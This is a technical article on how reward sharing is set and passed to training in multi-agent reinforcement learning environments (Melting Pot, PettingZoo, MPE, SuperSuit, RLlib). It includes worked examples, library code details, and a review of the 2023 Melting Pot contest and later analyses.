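Google DeepMind publishes two example training scripts with the Melting Pot games. One uses Stable-Baselines3, a training library meant for single agents, and the other uses RLlib, which supports several agents. DeepMind warns that neither script is a suggestion for getting good scores.

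Google DeepMind describes the Stable-Baselines3 example as "fully parameter shared". A GitHub user, elliottower, in *[Question] recommended way to convert gymnasium/gym v26 envs to SB3 VecEnvs*, posted its code while updating it for newer library versions. The wrapper around the game builds a dictionary of rewards with this expression:

`agent: timestep.reward[index] for index, agent in enumerate(self.agents)`

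Each player's entry is that player's own reward. The script then creates one PPO model for all the players, and the SuperSuit library presents the players to the model as if they were copies of a single-player game. The players therefore share weights, but each player's actions are trained only on that player's own reward. PettingZoo's *Stable-Baselines3 Tutorial* also uses one PPO model for all agents.

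The script trains on Commons Harvest: Open, the game in which selfish agents did worse than random ones in 2021. The script has no setting for group reward, so a user who wants the prosocial version has to replace each agent's reward in the dictionary with the average of all the agents' rewards.

Google DeepMind describes the RLlib example only as training agents "in self-play", which can mean one network in every slot or several networks that train against each other. In RLlib, whether agents share weights depends on the policy mapping, which Ray's *Multi-agent environments* explains is a function the user provides. The term "self-play" also doesn't specify which reward each policy receives, so users should check both the mapping and the rewards before they compare results.

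The Stable-Baselines3 example shares weights across agents, while both sets of published baselines used separate networks, one set with individual reward and the other with group reward. A gap between a user's results and the published ones may therefore come from weight sharing as well as from the algorithm.

### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 public contest in which people competed on the per-capita score. The four games were Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up, a berry-planting game for 16 players with different tastes, and a game in which nine players claim territory. Twenty-three teams reached the final, which used 51 scenarios they had not seen. The organisers set the scale by the best and worst baselines from the 2022 study, and eight teams scored above 1, which meant they beat the best baseline.

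The organisers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence, which they informally defined as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. They defined social welfare as the sum of all players' returns, including strangers', but ranked the teams only by focal return. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page, agents would have to cooperate to reach a high per-capita return, for example by punishing defectors.

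This was too optimistic. Trivedi and colleagues found that when focal teams earned high returns, the background players often earned low ones. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. The two cooperated well, and their score did not include the background agent's return.

The winning entry was hard-coded rather than trained. Its developers wrote separate rules for each game, including a way to tell focal players from background players. Trivedi and colleagues had not expected anyone to exploit that distinction. They report that hard-coded entries neglected the background players more severely than trained ones did, and that the top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others. In hindsight, they would have ranked teams game by game and used several measures of welfare.

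Among the entries that did learn, the choice of reward varied. The organisers' starter code used PPO agents that learned independently, and most teams built on it. One team added weight sharing between agents. Another summed the individual rewards and trained with VDN, a value-decomposition method, which made its objective cooperative. In Clean Up and the berry game, that team's agents learned bad habits when trained without competitors, so it added background players to the training. The leaderboard scored all these entries on the same scale, whichever reward they had trained on.

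Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, went back to the contest results to ask whether the winners were in fact more cooperative. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it demands. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these demands, among them reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions, and fitted a statistical model to each entry. The model gives the entry one ability value between 0 and 1 for each demand, plus a base value for demands that are absent. Its predicted score for a scenario is the product of seven numbers, one per demand. If the base value is 0.95 and a scenario demands only reciprocity (ability 0.6) and convention following (ability 0.8), the prediction is

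0.95⁵ × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.37

Entries with higher scores had higher base values, meaning they did especially well in scenarios that called for none of the seven skills. Some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and convention following. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

Some of the ability estimates are imprecise because few scenarios contain the corresponding demands. A more fundamental problem is that Tešić and colleagues infer the abilities from the focal score, so an entry that did well in a "reciprocity" scenario by attacking its partners would get a high value for reciprocity. The analysis can show that a high total score doesn't require these skills, but not how well an entry treated the strangers.

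### Individual rewards and the fleet owner

The main argument for benchmarks like Melting Pot is that most real interactions have mixed motives. People and companies share roads, fisheries and markets without sharing their gains. A single team reward removes the resulting conflicts before training starts. If the seven players in Clean Up shared one reward, they would still have to coordinate the cleaning, but none would gain by leaving it to the others.

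Individual rewards also let researchers train agents on either their own reward or a shared one in the same game. Averaging individual rewards takes one line of code, but a researcher cannot recover them from a team reward such as SMAC's. Leibo and colleagues averaged rewards to build their prosocial baselines, and researchers have since compared the two kinds of training in SocialJax, a newer suite of social dilemmas.

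The single-operator argument already made for SMAC applies here too, since a designer who owns all the agents may have no use for selfish ones. For such a designer, individual rewards are at most a way to speed up learning. They can also harm the designer's results, as in Clean Up, where selfish training left all seven players with no reward.

Many designers are somewhere between these two positions. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer whose team of self-driving cars shares the road with human drivers and competitors' cars, in proportions the manufacturer can't predict. If the manufacturer cares only about its own cars, its objective is the focal per-capita return.

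None of the baselines trained for that objective. Every player in the prosocial agents' training games belonged to the focal group, so rewarding the fleet was the same as rewarding everybody, and the agents had no chance to learn the difference. A manufacturer could instead include other drivers in training and average only its own cars' rewards. The 2021 results are a good reason not to train a team in isolation and then release it among strangers, but they provide little evidence about a team that trains on its own joint reward with strangers present. Such a team might be much harder to exploit. It might also learn to behave like the pair in the contest that killed the outsider and divided the land, since that outcome is good for the fleet.

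## Environments with a setting for how much reward is shared

SMAC gives every agent the team's reward, and Melting Pot gives each player its own. Other environments let the user choose through an argument in the call that creates the game. PettingZoo, a Python library of multi-agent environments, has included several such games with different defaults, so a training script that leaves the argument out can train selfish agents in one game and cooperative agents in another.

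Some of these games also allow a mix of individual and team reward as a compromise. Le and Ta (2026) explain in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* that a noisy team reward slows learning, while agents trained on their own rewards may disregard what is best for the team.

### Five games and their defaults

In Simple Spread, three agents try to cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. In Simple Reference, each of two agents has to reach a landmark, but only its partner knows which one. In Waterworld, agents eat food and avoid poison. In Multiwalker, two-legged robots carry a package together, and in Pursuit, agents surround fleeing targets on a grid.

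| Game | Setting and default | An agent's reward at the default | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | `local_ratio=0.5` | 0.5 × own collision penalty + 0.5 × team's distance term | mixed |
| Simple Reference | `local_ratio=0.5` | 0.5 × local reward + 0.5 × average of both local rewards | mixed |
| Waterworld | `local_ratio=1.0` | own reward | individual |
| Multiwalker | `shared_reward=True` | average of all robots' rewards | team |
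| Pursuit | `shared_reward=True` | rewards distributed among all pursuers | team |

The argument `local_ratio` sets the weight on the individual part of the reward, and the team part gets the remaining weight. `shared_reward` can only be on or off.

By default, Waterworld has five pursuers, and two of them must touch a piece of food at the same time to eat it. Each of the two then earns 10. According to Farama Foundation's *Waterworld*, a pursuer receives

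local_ratio × its own reward + (1 − local_ratio) × the average reward of all pursuers

One meal gives the five pursuers rewards of (10, 10, 0, 0, 0) at the default ratio, (7, 7, 2, 2, 2) at a ratio of 0.5 and (4, 4, 4, 4, 4) at 0. The total is always 20, because the ratio changes only how the reward is divided. If a training library averages the agents' rewards before learning, the ratio has no effect, because the average is always 4.

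The switch in Multiwalker has a fairly small effect because most of the reward is the same for every robot even with the switch off. All three robots earn the same amount when the package moves forward. By default, the game ends if one of them falls, and each robot loses 100, while the one that fell loses another 10. Ignoring the small rewards for posture, the robots receive (−110, −100, −100) with the switch off. Farama Foundation's *Multiwalker* describes the default, with the switch on, as a plain average, which gives each robot −103.3.

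In Pursuit, each pursuer that helps surround a target earns a reward of 5. The default setting in Farama Foundation's *Pursuit* distributes this reward among all eight pursuers, including those on the far side of the grid. The documentation gives no formula for the distribution. If four pursuers make a catch, a distant pursuer would receive 2.5 if the rewards are averaged or 20 if they are summed, and the objective would be cooperative in both cases.

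### Settings that change between versions

Multiwalker also had a `local_ratio` until version 8, which replaced it with a switch and, according to the version history, "fixed rewards". The switch cannot reproduce the even mixture of local and shared reward that users could set in version 7. Pursuit's version history also lists a change to reward sharing, in version 4.

PettingZoo's developers, Terry and colleagues, raise a game's version number whenever a change might affect learning results, so that such changes are visible. But they left Waterworld at version 4 through two changes to its reward code. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* list a change to the game's reward logic in library release 1.22.2 and, in 1.22.3, a fix for a bug that selected the wrong pursuer when adding rewards. Such a bug does the most harm under Waterworld's default, where it credits the wrong agent's action, and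 would have no effect with a ratio of 0.

In April 2026, PettingZoo release 1.26.0 removed Waterworld and the Multi Particle Environments (MPE), the family that includes Simple Spread and Simple Reference. The MPE games now have their own package, MPE2, with the same names and version numbers, according to Farama Foundation's *MPE (moved to MPE2)*. Simple Spread and Simple Reference still have a default ratio of 0.5 in MPE2.

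### One step of Simple Spread

In the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, the team reward is the negative sum of the distances from each landmark to its nearest agent. Collisions count only toward the individual reward, which is −1 for each collision the agent is in.

Suppose that in one step the distance term is −2.0 and agents 1 and 2 collide. At the default ratio, agents 1 and 2 each receive 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−2.0) = −1.5, and agent 3 receives −1.0. The table compares these rewards with those at ratios of 0 and 1 and with those in OpenAI's original version of the game.

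| Version | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −6.0 |
| Ratio 0.5 (default) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Ratio 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| OpenAI's original | −11.0 | −11.0 | −11.0 | −33.0 |

Changing the ratio in this game changes the task as well as who gets the reward. At 0, collisions carry no penalty. At 1, the landmarks don't affect the reward, so agents that scatter to the corners and stay there get a perfect score. The ratio also changes the total reward for the same behavior, so returns from different ratios are not comparable.

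Setting the ratio to 0 in Simple Spread removes the collision penalties. A user who wants fully cooperative training might reasonably expect the agents to share them, as they would in Waterworld. A wrapper in MindSpore (2023), Huawei's machine-learning software, sets the ratio to 0 for an older version of Simple Spread. If that version's reward had the same two parts, the wrapper's agents never learn to avoid each other. MPE2 explicitly offers an optional first stage of training without a collision penalty, and a second stage restores it, according to Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*.

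### The sum in the original particle environments

The games come from OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment* (2018), where the reward function of Simple Spread gives each agent the distance term and its own collision penalties together. A flag called `collaborative` then decides what happens to the list of rewards. The scenario sets it to true, and in that case the environment runs:

`reward_n = [reward] * self.n`

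Here `reward` is the sum over all agents, so every agent receives the sum. In the example step, the individual rewards should be −3, −3 and −2, for a sum of −8. The actual sum is −11 because the code also compares each agent with itself, finds a distance of zero, and counts a collision. This lowers the sum by 3 in every step. No action can change that, so it doesn't affect which behaviour earns the most, but it does lower the published returns. PettingZoo's version doesn't count these self-collisions.

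The difference between a sum and a mixture affects behaviour because it changes how much extra distance an agent should accept to avoid a collision. In the original, a collision lowers every agent's reward by 2 and each extra unit of distance lowers it by 3, so an agent should accept up to two thirds of a unit to avoid one collision. Under PettingZoo's default, an agent involved in a collision loses 0.5, the same as for a unit of distance, so it should accept up to a whole unit. The three agents' total reward, however, falls by 1 for a collision and by 1.5 for a unit of distance, which again gives a limit of two thirds. PettingZoo's agents are thus more careful about collisions than their total reward justifies, because an agent bears half the penalty for its collision but only a third of the penalty for leaving a landmark uncovered.

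Farama Foundation's *MPE* lists "making the rewards consistent" among several minor fixes to OpenAI's code. This changed the objective of Simple Spread, which kept its name. PettingZoo's file still sets `collaborative` to true although its agents receive different rewards, so a reader who knows the flag from OpenAI's code could easily assume that they receive the same one. The training library OpenRL has its own copy of Simple Spread, which keeps OpenAI's reward function and the extra collision.

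OpenAI's games can also share rewards without the flag. In Simple Tag, three predators chase one faster agent, and the reward function gives each predator 10 when any of them catches it. A larger version with food and hiding places mixes shared and individual rewards, though no setting shows this. Every predator gets 5 for any catch but loses a tenth of its own distance to the nearest prey.

### When the local reward is the partner's success

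In Simple Reference, each agent's local reward depends on how far its partner is from the partner's target landmark, according to Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_reference.simple_reference*. The agent knows that target and can tell the partner about it, so the local reward measures how well the agent communicates. Farama Foundation's *Simple Reference* instead describes the local reward as the agent's distance to its own target landmark.

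At a ratio of 1, an agent's movement would affect only its partner's reward, so the agent would have a reason to send useful messages but none to act on those it receives. The team part of the reward gives it a reason to move. At the default, the agent's reward is based 75 per cent on its partner's distance and 25 per cent on its own. Suppose agent 1 is 0.4 from its target and agent 2 is 1.0 from its own. Agent 1 then receives −0.85 and agent 2 receives −0.55, so agent 1 gets the lower reward even though it is closer to its target.

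### A mixed reward in the prisoner's dilemma

Mixing does not necessarily lead to behaviour halfway between the selfish and the cooperative result. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a shared policy cooperates with probability p, and it ends up always defecting under individual reward and always cooperating under team reward. With Waterworld's formula at a ratio of 0.5, each agent's reward is

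0.5 × own + 0.5 × (own + other) / 2 = 0.75 × own + 0.25 × other

Mutual cooperation still gives 3 and mutual defection 1. A cooperator whose partner defects now receives 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, and the defector receives 3.75. Cooperating therefore earns 3p + 1.25(1 − p) on average, and defecting earns 3.75p + (1 − p). The difference is

(1.25 + 1.75p) − (1 + 2.75p) = 0.25 − p

This gradient is positive below p = 0.25 and negative above it, so training settles at 25 per cent cooperation wherever it starts. Each agent then earns about 1.69 per game before mixing, compared with 1 if both always defect and 3 if both always cooperate.

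The same calculation works for any mixture. If w is the weight on the other agent's reward and 1 − w is the weight on the agent's own, the gradient is 5w − 1 − p.

| `local_ratio` | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward | Gradient | Cooperation after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1 − p | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −p | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 − p | 25% |
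| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.5 − p | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 − p | 100% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.5 − p | 100% |

Let w be the weight an agent puts on its partner's reward, with 1 − w on its own. Raising w from 0 to 0.2 doesn't change the agent's best choice, which is to defect whatever its partner does. Against a defector, defecting raises the agent's reward by 1 and reduces its partner's by 4, so the agent prefers to cooperate once 4w is greater than 1 − w, which happens above w = 0.2. Against a cooperator, defecting raises the agent's reward by 2 and reduces its partner's by 3, so the agent prefers to cooperate once 3w is greater than 2(1 − w), which happens above w = 0.4. Above that weight, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the partner does, and raising w further has no effect on the choice.

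With a default of 0.5, how much agents cooperate depends on the game. In this game they mostly defect. If defecting gained an agent less or hurt its partner more, the same ratio could be enough for full cooperation.

### Team spirit

The best-known mixed reward belongs to OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Copies of one network controlled the five heroes of a team, and each hero's reward included the term

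(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the average reward of its team

OpenAI called the weight τ "team spirit". The formula is the same as Waterworld's, with τ in place of 1 − local_ratio. If one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, that hero receives 1 at τ = 0, 0.6 at τ = 0.5 and 0.2 at τ = 1. Each teammate receives 0, 0.1 and 0.2 at those same values of τ.

OpenAI raised τ towards 1 during training. Low values make the reward less noisy, so basic skills are easier to learn. The final objective was the team's success, so the individual part of the reward was a temporary aid. In Simple Spread, by contrast, the default ratio stays at 0.5 throughout training, so individual reward remains part of the objective.

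The prisoner's dilemma illustrates what such a schedule can do when interests conflict. If τ rose slowly from 0 to 1, the policy would always defect until τ reached 0.4, cooperate increasingly often as τ rose to 0.8, and always cooperate after that. Stopping the schedule halfway, at τ = 0.5, would leave the policy cooperating 25 per cent of the time.

### How much sharing a game needs

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, moved the weight in the same direction for a different purpose. They wanted to find the point at which selfishly trained agents start to cooperate. In their scheme, called reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

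s × own reward + (1 − s) / (n − 1) × sum of the others' rewards

Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward. At s = 1 it is trained only on its own reward, and at s = 1/n, where n is the number of agents, it is trained on the team's average. The self-interest level is the largest s at which all agents still prefer to cooperate. For the prisoner's dilemma above it is 60 per cent, since each player has to give the other 40 per cent of its reward.

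Nobody can work out the level of a complex game by hand, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training PPO agents in three Melting Pot games. They started with a single player and added others one at a time, with every agent keeping its whole reward. In Commons Harvest, two to four players held back enough for the apples to grow back, but with five to seven the harvest collapsed. Each agent bears a smaller part of the cost of slower regrowth as the group grows. From these selfish policies, Willis and colleagues then lowered s in stages. The group's total reward at the end of each stage, averaged over five runs, was:

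| Share kept | Commons Harvest, 7 agents | Clean Up, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | | 4,313 |

The level is the largest share of its own reward that each agent could keep without making the total reward statistically worse than the best total. It is between 29 and 33 per cent for Commons Harvest and between 25 and 29 per cent for Clean Up. With seven agents and a ratio of 0.5, each agent would keep 57 per cent of its own reward under Waterworld's formula, far above both levels. The ratio would have to be below 0.2 to reach either.

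These thresholds are rough. The stages ran in sequence, so agents at a lower share had also trained for longer. In a second test, Willis and colleagues started from policies that had only played alone. These learned to cooperate even at a share slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. Agents that have already learned to act selfishly seem to need more reward sharing to cooperate than agents that have not.

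The second test also compared the estimated level with a full team reward. Both led to cooperation, but the estimated level did best in both games. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps more of its own reward can more easily tell what its actions achieved, which would reduce the lazy-agent problem.

Willis and colleagues gave every agent its own network so that the agents could take on different roles. In a recording of Clean Up from before the agents exchange rewards, three players clean the river at first and leave as soon as apples appear. After the exchange, one of them cleans full-time and eats no apples, and its reward comes from its share of the others' harvest. The thresholds may be different for agents that share weights, because it would be harder for them to specialise.

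Sharing did not help in the third game, Externality Mushrooms. Red mushrooms reward only the player that eats them, while green ones reward everybody. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish player does better in the long run by eating green ones and letting the others spread them. The game therefore only looks like a social dilemma. The agents had already learned to eat green mushrooms while the group was growing, and their total reward fell slightly as they shared more. Willis and colleagues think sharing rewards made the best selfish strategy harder to learn.

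## How PettingZoo and RLlib pass rewards to a shared policy

PettingZoo returns rewards in the same format regardless of the environment's settings. The training script calls `step()` with a dictionary of actions and gets back a dictionary of rewards, each with one entry per agent. According to PettingZoo's *Parallel API*, the design follows the partially observable stochastic game, a model in which every agent has its own reward function. The interface has no field for a team reward and no setting for the objective, so the code that receives the dictionary determines the objective.

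PettingZoo has a second interface for games in which agents take turns. Its `last()` function returns the reward that the agent about to move has collected since its previous move, according to PettingZoo's *Basic Usage*. If agent 2's move makes agent 1 lose a point, only agent 1 gets the −1, at the start of its next turn.

Many users train a shared network on these games with Stable-Baselines3 or RLlib. Both libraries train each action on the reward of the agent that took it, unless the user groups the agents in RLlib.

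### SuperSuit turns agents into separate games

Stable-Baselines3 can gather data faster by running many copies of a single-agent environment side by side, as a vector environment. Each step returns an array with one reward per copy.

SuperSuit, a package of wrappers for PettingZoo, uses this array. Its function `pettingzoo_env_to_vec_env` gives each agent in a game its own slot for its observation and reward, according to SuperSuit's *Wrappers for Gym and PettingZoo*. A second function, `concat_vec_envs`, then adds copies of the whole game. The Waterworld script in PettingZoo's *SB3* tutorial uses eight copies with five pursuers each, so one PPO model controls 40 slots.

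Suppose a two-agent game lasts three steps. Agent 2 earns 1 in the first step, agent 1 earns 3 in the last, and all other rewards are 0. For simplicity, there is no discounting and the network predicts a return of 1 for every observation. The advantage at each step is then the total reward from that step onwards minus 1.

| Step | Rewards (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 1: reward from here on | Agent 1: advantage | Agent 2: reward from here on | Agent 2: advantage |
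|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 3 | +2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 3 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 3 | +2 | 0 | −1 |

PPO computes advantages separately for each agent's column, because it treats the columns as unrelated games. It then pools the six observations, actions and advantages and updates the network on random batches of them. The update makes agent 1's three actions more likely and agent 2's last two less likely.

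With a team reward, the rewards per step would be 1, 0 and 3, so the total reward from each step onwards would be 4, 3 and 3. If the network predicted 2 at each step, the sum of its two earlier predictions, both agents would get advantages of +2, +1 and +1. Agent 2's last two actions would become more likely, whether or not they helped agent 1 earn its 3 points.

One later step does use both agents' advantages together. By default, Stable-Baselines3 subtracts each portion's average advantage from every advantage in that portion, then rescales the results. In the example, the average is 0.67, so before rescaling, agent 1's advantages fall to +1.33 and agent 2's fall to −0.67, −1.67 and −1.67. The subtraction shifts every advantage in the portion by the same amount, regardless of which agent acted or what the action led to. It therefore does not give agent 2 credit for agent 1's points, though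 a reader of the code could mistake it for reward sharing.

A comment in the Waterworld script describes the game as a cooperative environment, but the script passes no settings to the game. `local_ratio` therefore stays at its default of 1.0, and each pursuer trains only on its own reward. The pursuers may still learn to work together, since it takes two of them to eat. Training on the team objective requires adding `local_ratio=0` to the script's empty list of settings. Running the script at all requires a PettingZoo release that still includes Waterworld.

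PettingZoo warns that its Stable-Baselines3 tutorials are only demonstrations, but other projects have adopted the same conversion. IDSIA Robotics' *Multi-agent Pettingzoo Environment* applies it to a robot navigation simulator, and poke-env's *Self-play reinforcement learning with SuperSuit* applies it to Pokémon battles. In the Pokémon script, two copies of a two-player battle fill four slots, and each update uses 3,072 decisions, half from each side. A player receives 30 points for winning. The players need separate rewards for the same reason as in Pong.

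### Wrappers that change the rewards on the way

No SuperSuit function averages or sums rewards across agents. The general-purpose one, `reward_lambda_v0`, applies a user's formula to each agent's reward separately, so the formula can double a reward or flip its sign but can't use teammates' rewards. A user who wants a team reward in a game without a setting for it has to write a wrapper.

Two of SuperSuit's other functions can change how much of their rewards agents share, although they serve other purposes. By default, `clip_reward_v0` clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, a common way to handle games with large scores. In the Waterworld example, clipping turns the rewards for one meal from (10, 10, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) at the default ratio, and from (7, 7, 2, 2, 2) into (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) at a ratio of 0.5. In the second case, the two pursuers that ate get the same reward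 as the three that did not, so clipping has turned a mixed reward into a team reward for this event.

The other function is `black_death`. The conversion to a vector environment needs a fixed number of agents, so this wrapper keeps each dead agent in its slot with a blank observation and a reward of 0. The zero rewards are harmless if rewards are individual, but in a game with a team reward, an agent that dies for its team gets no share of what the team earns afterwards. SMAC instead gives the whole team the same reward until the battle ends, so an agent that sacrifices itself can still be rewarded for the victory.

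SuperSuit has carried a notice since August 2025 that it is semi-deprecated. Its maintainers only keep it working with new versions of PettingZoo until they can move its functions into PettingZoo itself. SuperSuit 3.11.0 came out in May 2026. Users will have to check the rewards again after the functions move.

### Policy mapping in RLlib

RLlib is the reinforcement learning library of Ray, a system for running Python programs on many machines. RLlib's own environments return a dictionary of rewards keyed by agent, much as PettingZoo's do. The dictionary can include agents that have not just acted, so one agent's action can trigger a reward for another. Ray's older interface adds up such rewards and delivers them with the rewarded agent's next observation, as `last()` does in PettingZoo.

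The policy mapping is a function that takes an agent's name and returns the name of a policy. In an example from Ray's guide, all traffic lights use one policy and each car uses either `car1` or `car2`, chosen at random. Each policy can have its own training settings. The example gives `car1` a discount factor of 0.85, so a reward five steps away counts for 44 per cent of an immediate one. A mapping can therefore change the weight of future rewards in an agent's training without changing the rewards in the dictionary.

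If the user defines no policies, RLlib creates one called `default_policy` and assigns every agent to it, according to a reply in the Ray forum thread *I'm confused about how policy mapping works in configuration*. Ray's 2024 source code confirms this, since the default mapping function ignores the agent's name and always returns the same policy. RLlib agents therefore share weights by default, and a user may not have decided that they should.

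Ray's 2024 reference for RLlib's `multi_agent()` settings covers the policies, the mapping from agents to policies, which policies to train, what to add to the observations and how to count steps. None of the settings concerns the reward, including whether agents share it.

For PPO, RLlib computes advantages from each agent's experience in each episode separately, then merges the results into a batch for each policy. In *How to concat rollout batches before computing GAE?* (GAE is the usual formula for advantages in PPO), a forum user wanted to subtract the average reward of all the collected data before computing advantages, but found that RLlib had already computed them before merging the data. In the three-step game above, RLlib with `default_policy` would compute the same six advantages as Stable-Baselines3.

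The score in RLlib's training logs is the sum of the agents' rewards, but RLlib computes it separately from the advantages. Some users have concluded from these logs that RLlib also sums the rewards for training.

### A wrapper that expects cooperation

RLlib can also run PettingZoo games through a wrapper in Ray's *pettingzoo_env.py*. The wrapper's docstring lists as an "important limitation" that the games should be positive-sum and that "Agents are expected to cooperate to maximize reward". According to the docstring, this isn't a hard restriction, but standard algorithms are not expected to work well in highly competitive games.

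The wrapper passes on each agent's own reward, though the wording above could suggest that it trains agents for the team. For games with simultaneous moves, it returns PettingZoo's dictionary of rewards unchanged. For games with turns, it copies each agent's reward from `last()` into that agent's entry. If two agents play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section through this wrapper, each trains on its own reward and the shared policy learns to defect.

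The docstring's sample code doesn't illustrate cooperation either, because it loads Prison, the debugging game in which no agent can affect another's reward. Agents also can't affect each other's rewards in the multi-agent CartPole game that Terry and colleagues use to illustrate RLlib's interface, which consists of separate copies of a single-player game. Testing on environments like these can show that the software runs, but not whether it trains on individual or summed rewards.

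### Grouping agents adds up their rewards

RLlib does add rewards together in one case. A user can call `with_agent_groups()` to make several agents into one, whose observation is the list of its members' observations and whose action is the list of their actions. In Ray's *group_agents_wrapper.py*, the line that handles the reward is:

`rewards[agent_id] = sum(rew)`

`rew` is the list of the members' rewards, and `agent_id` is by this point the name of the group. In the three-step game, the group of two agents receives rewards of 1, 0 and 3. If the network predicts 2 for the group, the advantages are +2, +1 and +1, as in the earlier team version. Each advantage applies to the joint action, so if the policy draws the members' actions separately, the same advantage weights every member's action. The update therefore has the team form, including the cross-terms.

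The wrapper saves the original rewards in the info field, which holds extra data that PPO does not train on. Ray's current guide and source code both call this entry `individual_rewards`, but the wrapper file stores it as `_group_rewards`, so a script that follows the guide will look for the original rewards under the wrong name.

Besides summing the rewards, grouping gives one policy every member's observations and has it choose all their actions at once, which Ray calls centralised execution. If a grouped team does better than an ungrouped one, the cause may be the summed reward, the extra information, or both. An experimenter can change only the reward by leaving the agents ungrouped and writing the team's total into every entry of the reward dictionary. The wrapper also raises an error if a member is missing from the observations or rewards, so it does not suit games in which agents drop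 out one by one.

According to Ray's guide, grouping agents "is required to leverage algorithms such as Q-Mix". QMIX is a value-decomposition method that needs a team reward. RLlib still sums the rewards of grouped agents, but it no longer includes QMIX. Ray's developers had moved the algorithm to a separate collection, `rllib_contrib`. A change proposed by sven1977 (2024) removed that collection and advised users to use an older release or rewrite the algorithm for the new interface. A reply in *Incorporating QMIX and VDN?* recommends any version below 2.37.0 to people who still need it. Ray's *Algorithms* lists PPO, DQN, SAC and several others, but no value-decomposition method.

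People who group agents today therefore have other reasons, and they may not expect the rewards to be summed. In *Achieving individual rewards with agent grouping*, a user describes building agents that exchange messages within a step, before any of them acts. The user grouped the agents to process them together, but grouping also summed their rewards, which the user did not want. The user was testing on Simple Spread with two agents. If they collide while the distance term is −2.0, each should receive −1.5 at the default ratio, but the group receives −3.0.

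RLlib has no setting to turn off the sum. The user would have to take the original rewards from the info field and write code to compute an advantage for each member. Dividing the sum by the number of agents would not help, since both agents would still be trained on each other's collisions.

### One earns 35, the other 55

In *Multi agent policy optimization in competitive settings*, another forum user asked almost exactly the question this chain of code answers. In the user's example, agents A and B share one PPO policy in RLlib and choose whether to cooperate. Acting alone, A earns 35 and B earns 55, but if they cooperate, each earns 50.

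The user expected the policy to learn to cooperate if RLlib trains on the sum of the rewards, because cooperating raises the total from 90 to 100. If RLlib instead trains each agent on its own reward, the user expected B never to cooperate, because B loses 5 by doing so. The user hoped RLlib would train on individual rewards and asked whether it could do that with shared parameters.

RLlib trains each agent on its own reward, but B may still learn to cooperate. The post does not cover the case where only one agent tries to cooperate, so we assume that cooperation takes both agents and that otherwise each earns its solo reward. We also assume that the policy cannot tell whether it is playing A or B, so both cooperate with the same probability p.

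When A chooses to cooperate, it earns 50 with probability p and 35 otherwise, which is 35 + 15p on average. Acting alone earns it 35, so cooperating is worth 15p more. For B, cooperating gives 55 − 5p against 55 alone, a loss of 5p. Both agents' experience trains the same number, and the two effects add up:

15p − 5p = 10p

This is positive whenever p is above 0. Training raises p until both agents always cooperate, and B ends up with 50 although it could have had 55. The calculation never credits B with A's reward. The policy learns to cooperate because both agents share the same p, and A's incentive to cooperate is three times as strong as B's incentive not to.

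Learning will be noisy because the value estimate is also the same for both agents. At p = 0.5, A earns 38.75 on average and B earns 53.75, so the best single prediction is 46.25. Acting alone then has an advantage of −11.25 for A and +8.75 for B, mostly because A's average is below the prediction and B's is above it. These gaps between average and prediction apply equally to cooperating and to acting alone, so their effects cancel out over many games.

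With an identifier added to each agent's observation, A can cooperate with probability p and B with a different probability, q. Cooperating raises A's expected reward by 15q and lowers B's by 5p. B's probability therefore falls towards 0, as the user expected. A's incentive to cooperate shrinks with it, since cooperating makes no difference if B always refuses. A ends up earning 35 and B 55.

With summed rewards, cooperation earns the pair 100 instead of 90. Each agent's expected gain from cooperating is 10 times the probability that its partner cooperates, and both learn to cooperate whether or not they have identifiers.

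| Policy and reward | Effect of choosing to cooperate | After training | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, no identifier, own rewards | 15p for A, −5p for B, added together | both cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| One policy with identifier, own rewards | 15q for A, −5p for B | B refuses | 35 | 55 |
| Two policies, own rewards | 15q for A, −5p for B | B refuses | 35 | 55 |
| Summed rewards | 10q for A, 10p for B | both cooperate | 50 | 50 |

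The first and last rows end in the same behaviour, so without an identifier the user could not have found out by experiment which reward RLlib trains on. They match because cooperation needs both agents, so B's choice affects A's reward exactly as much as A's own choice does. The cross-terms therefore equal the individual terms, and the team gradient is 20p, twice the individual one. The two gradients would point the same way for any values of the three rewards.

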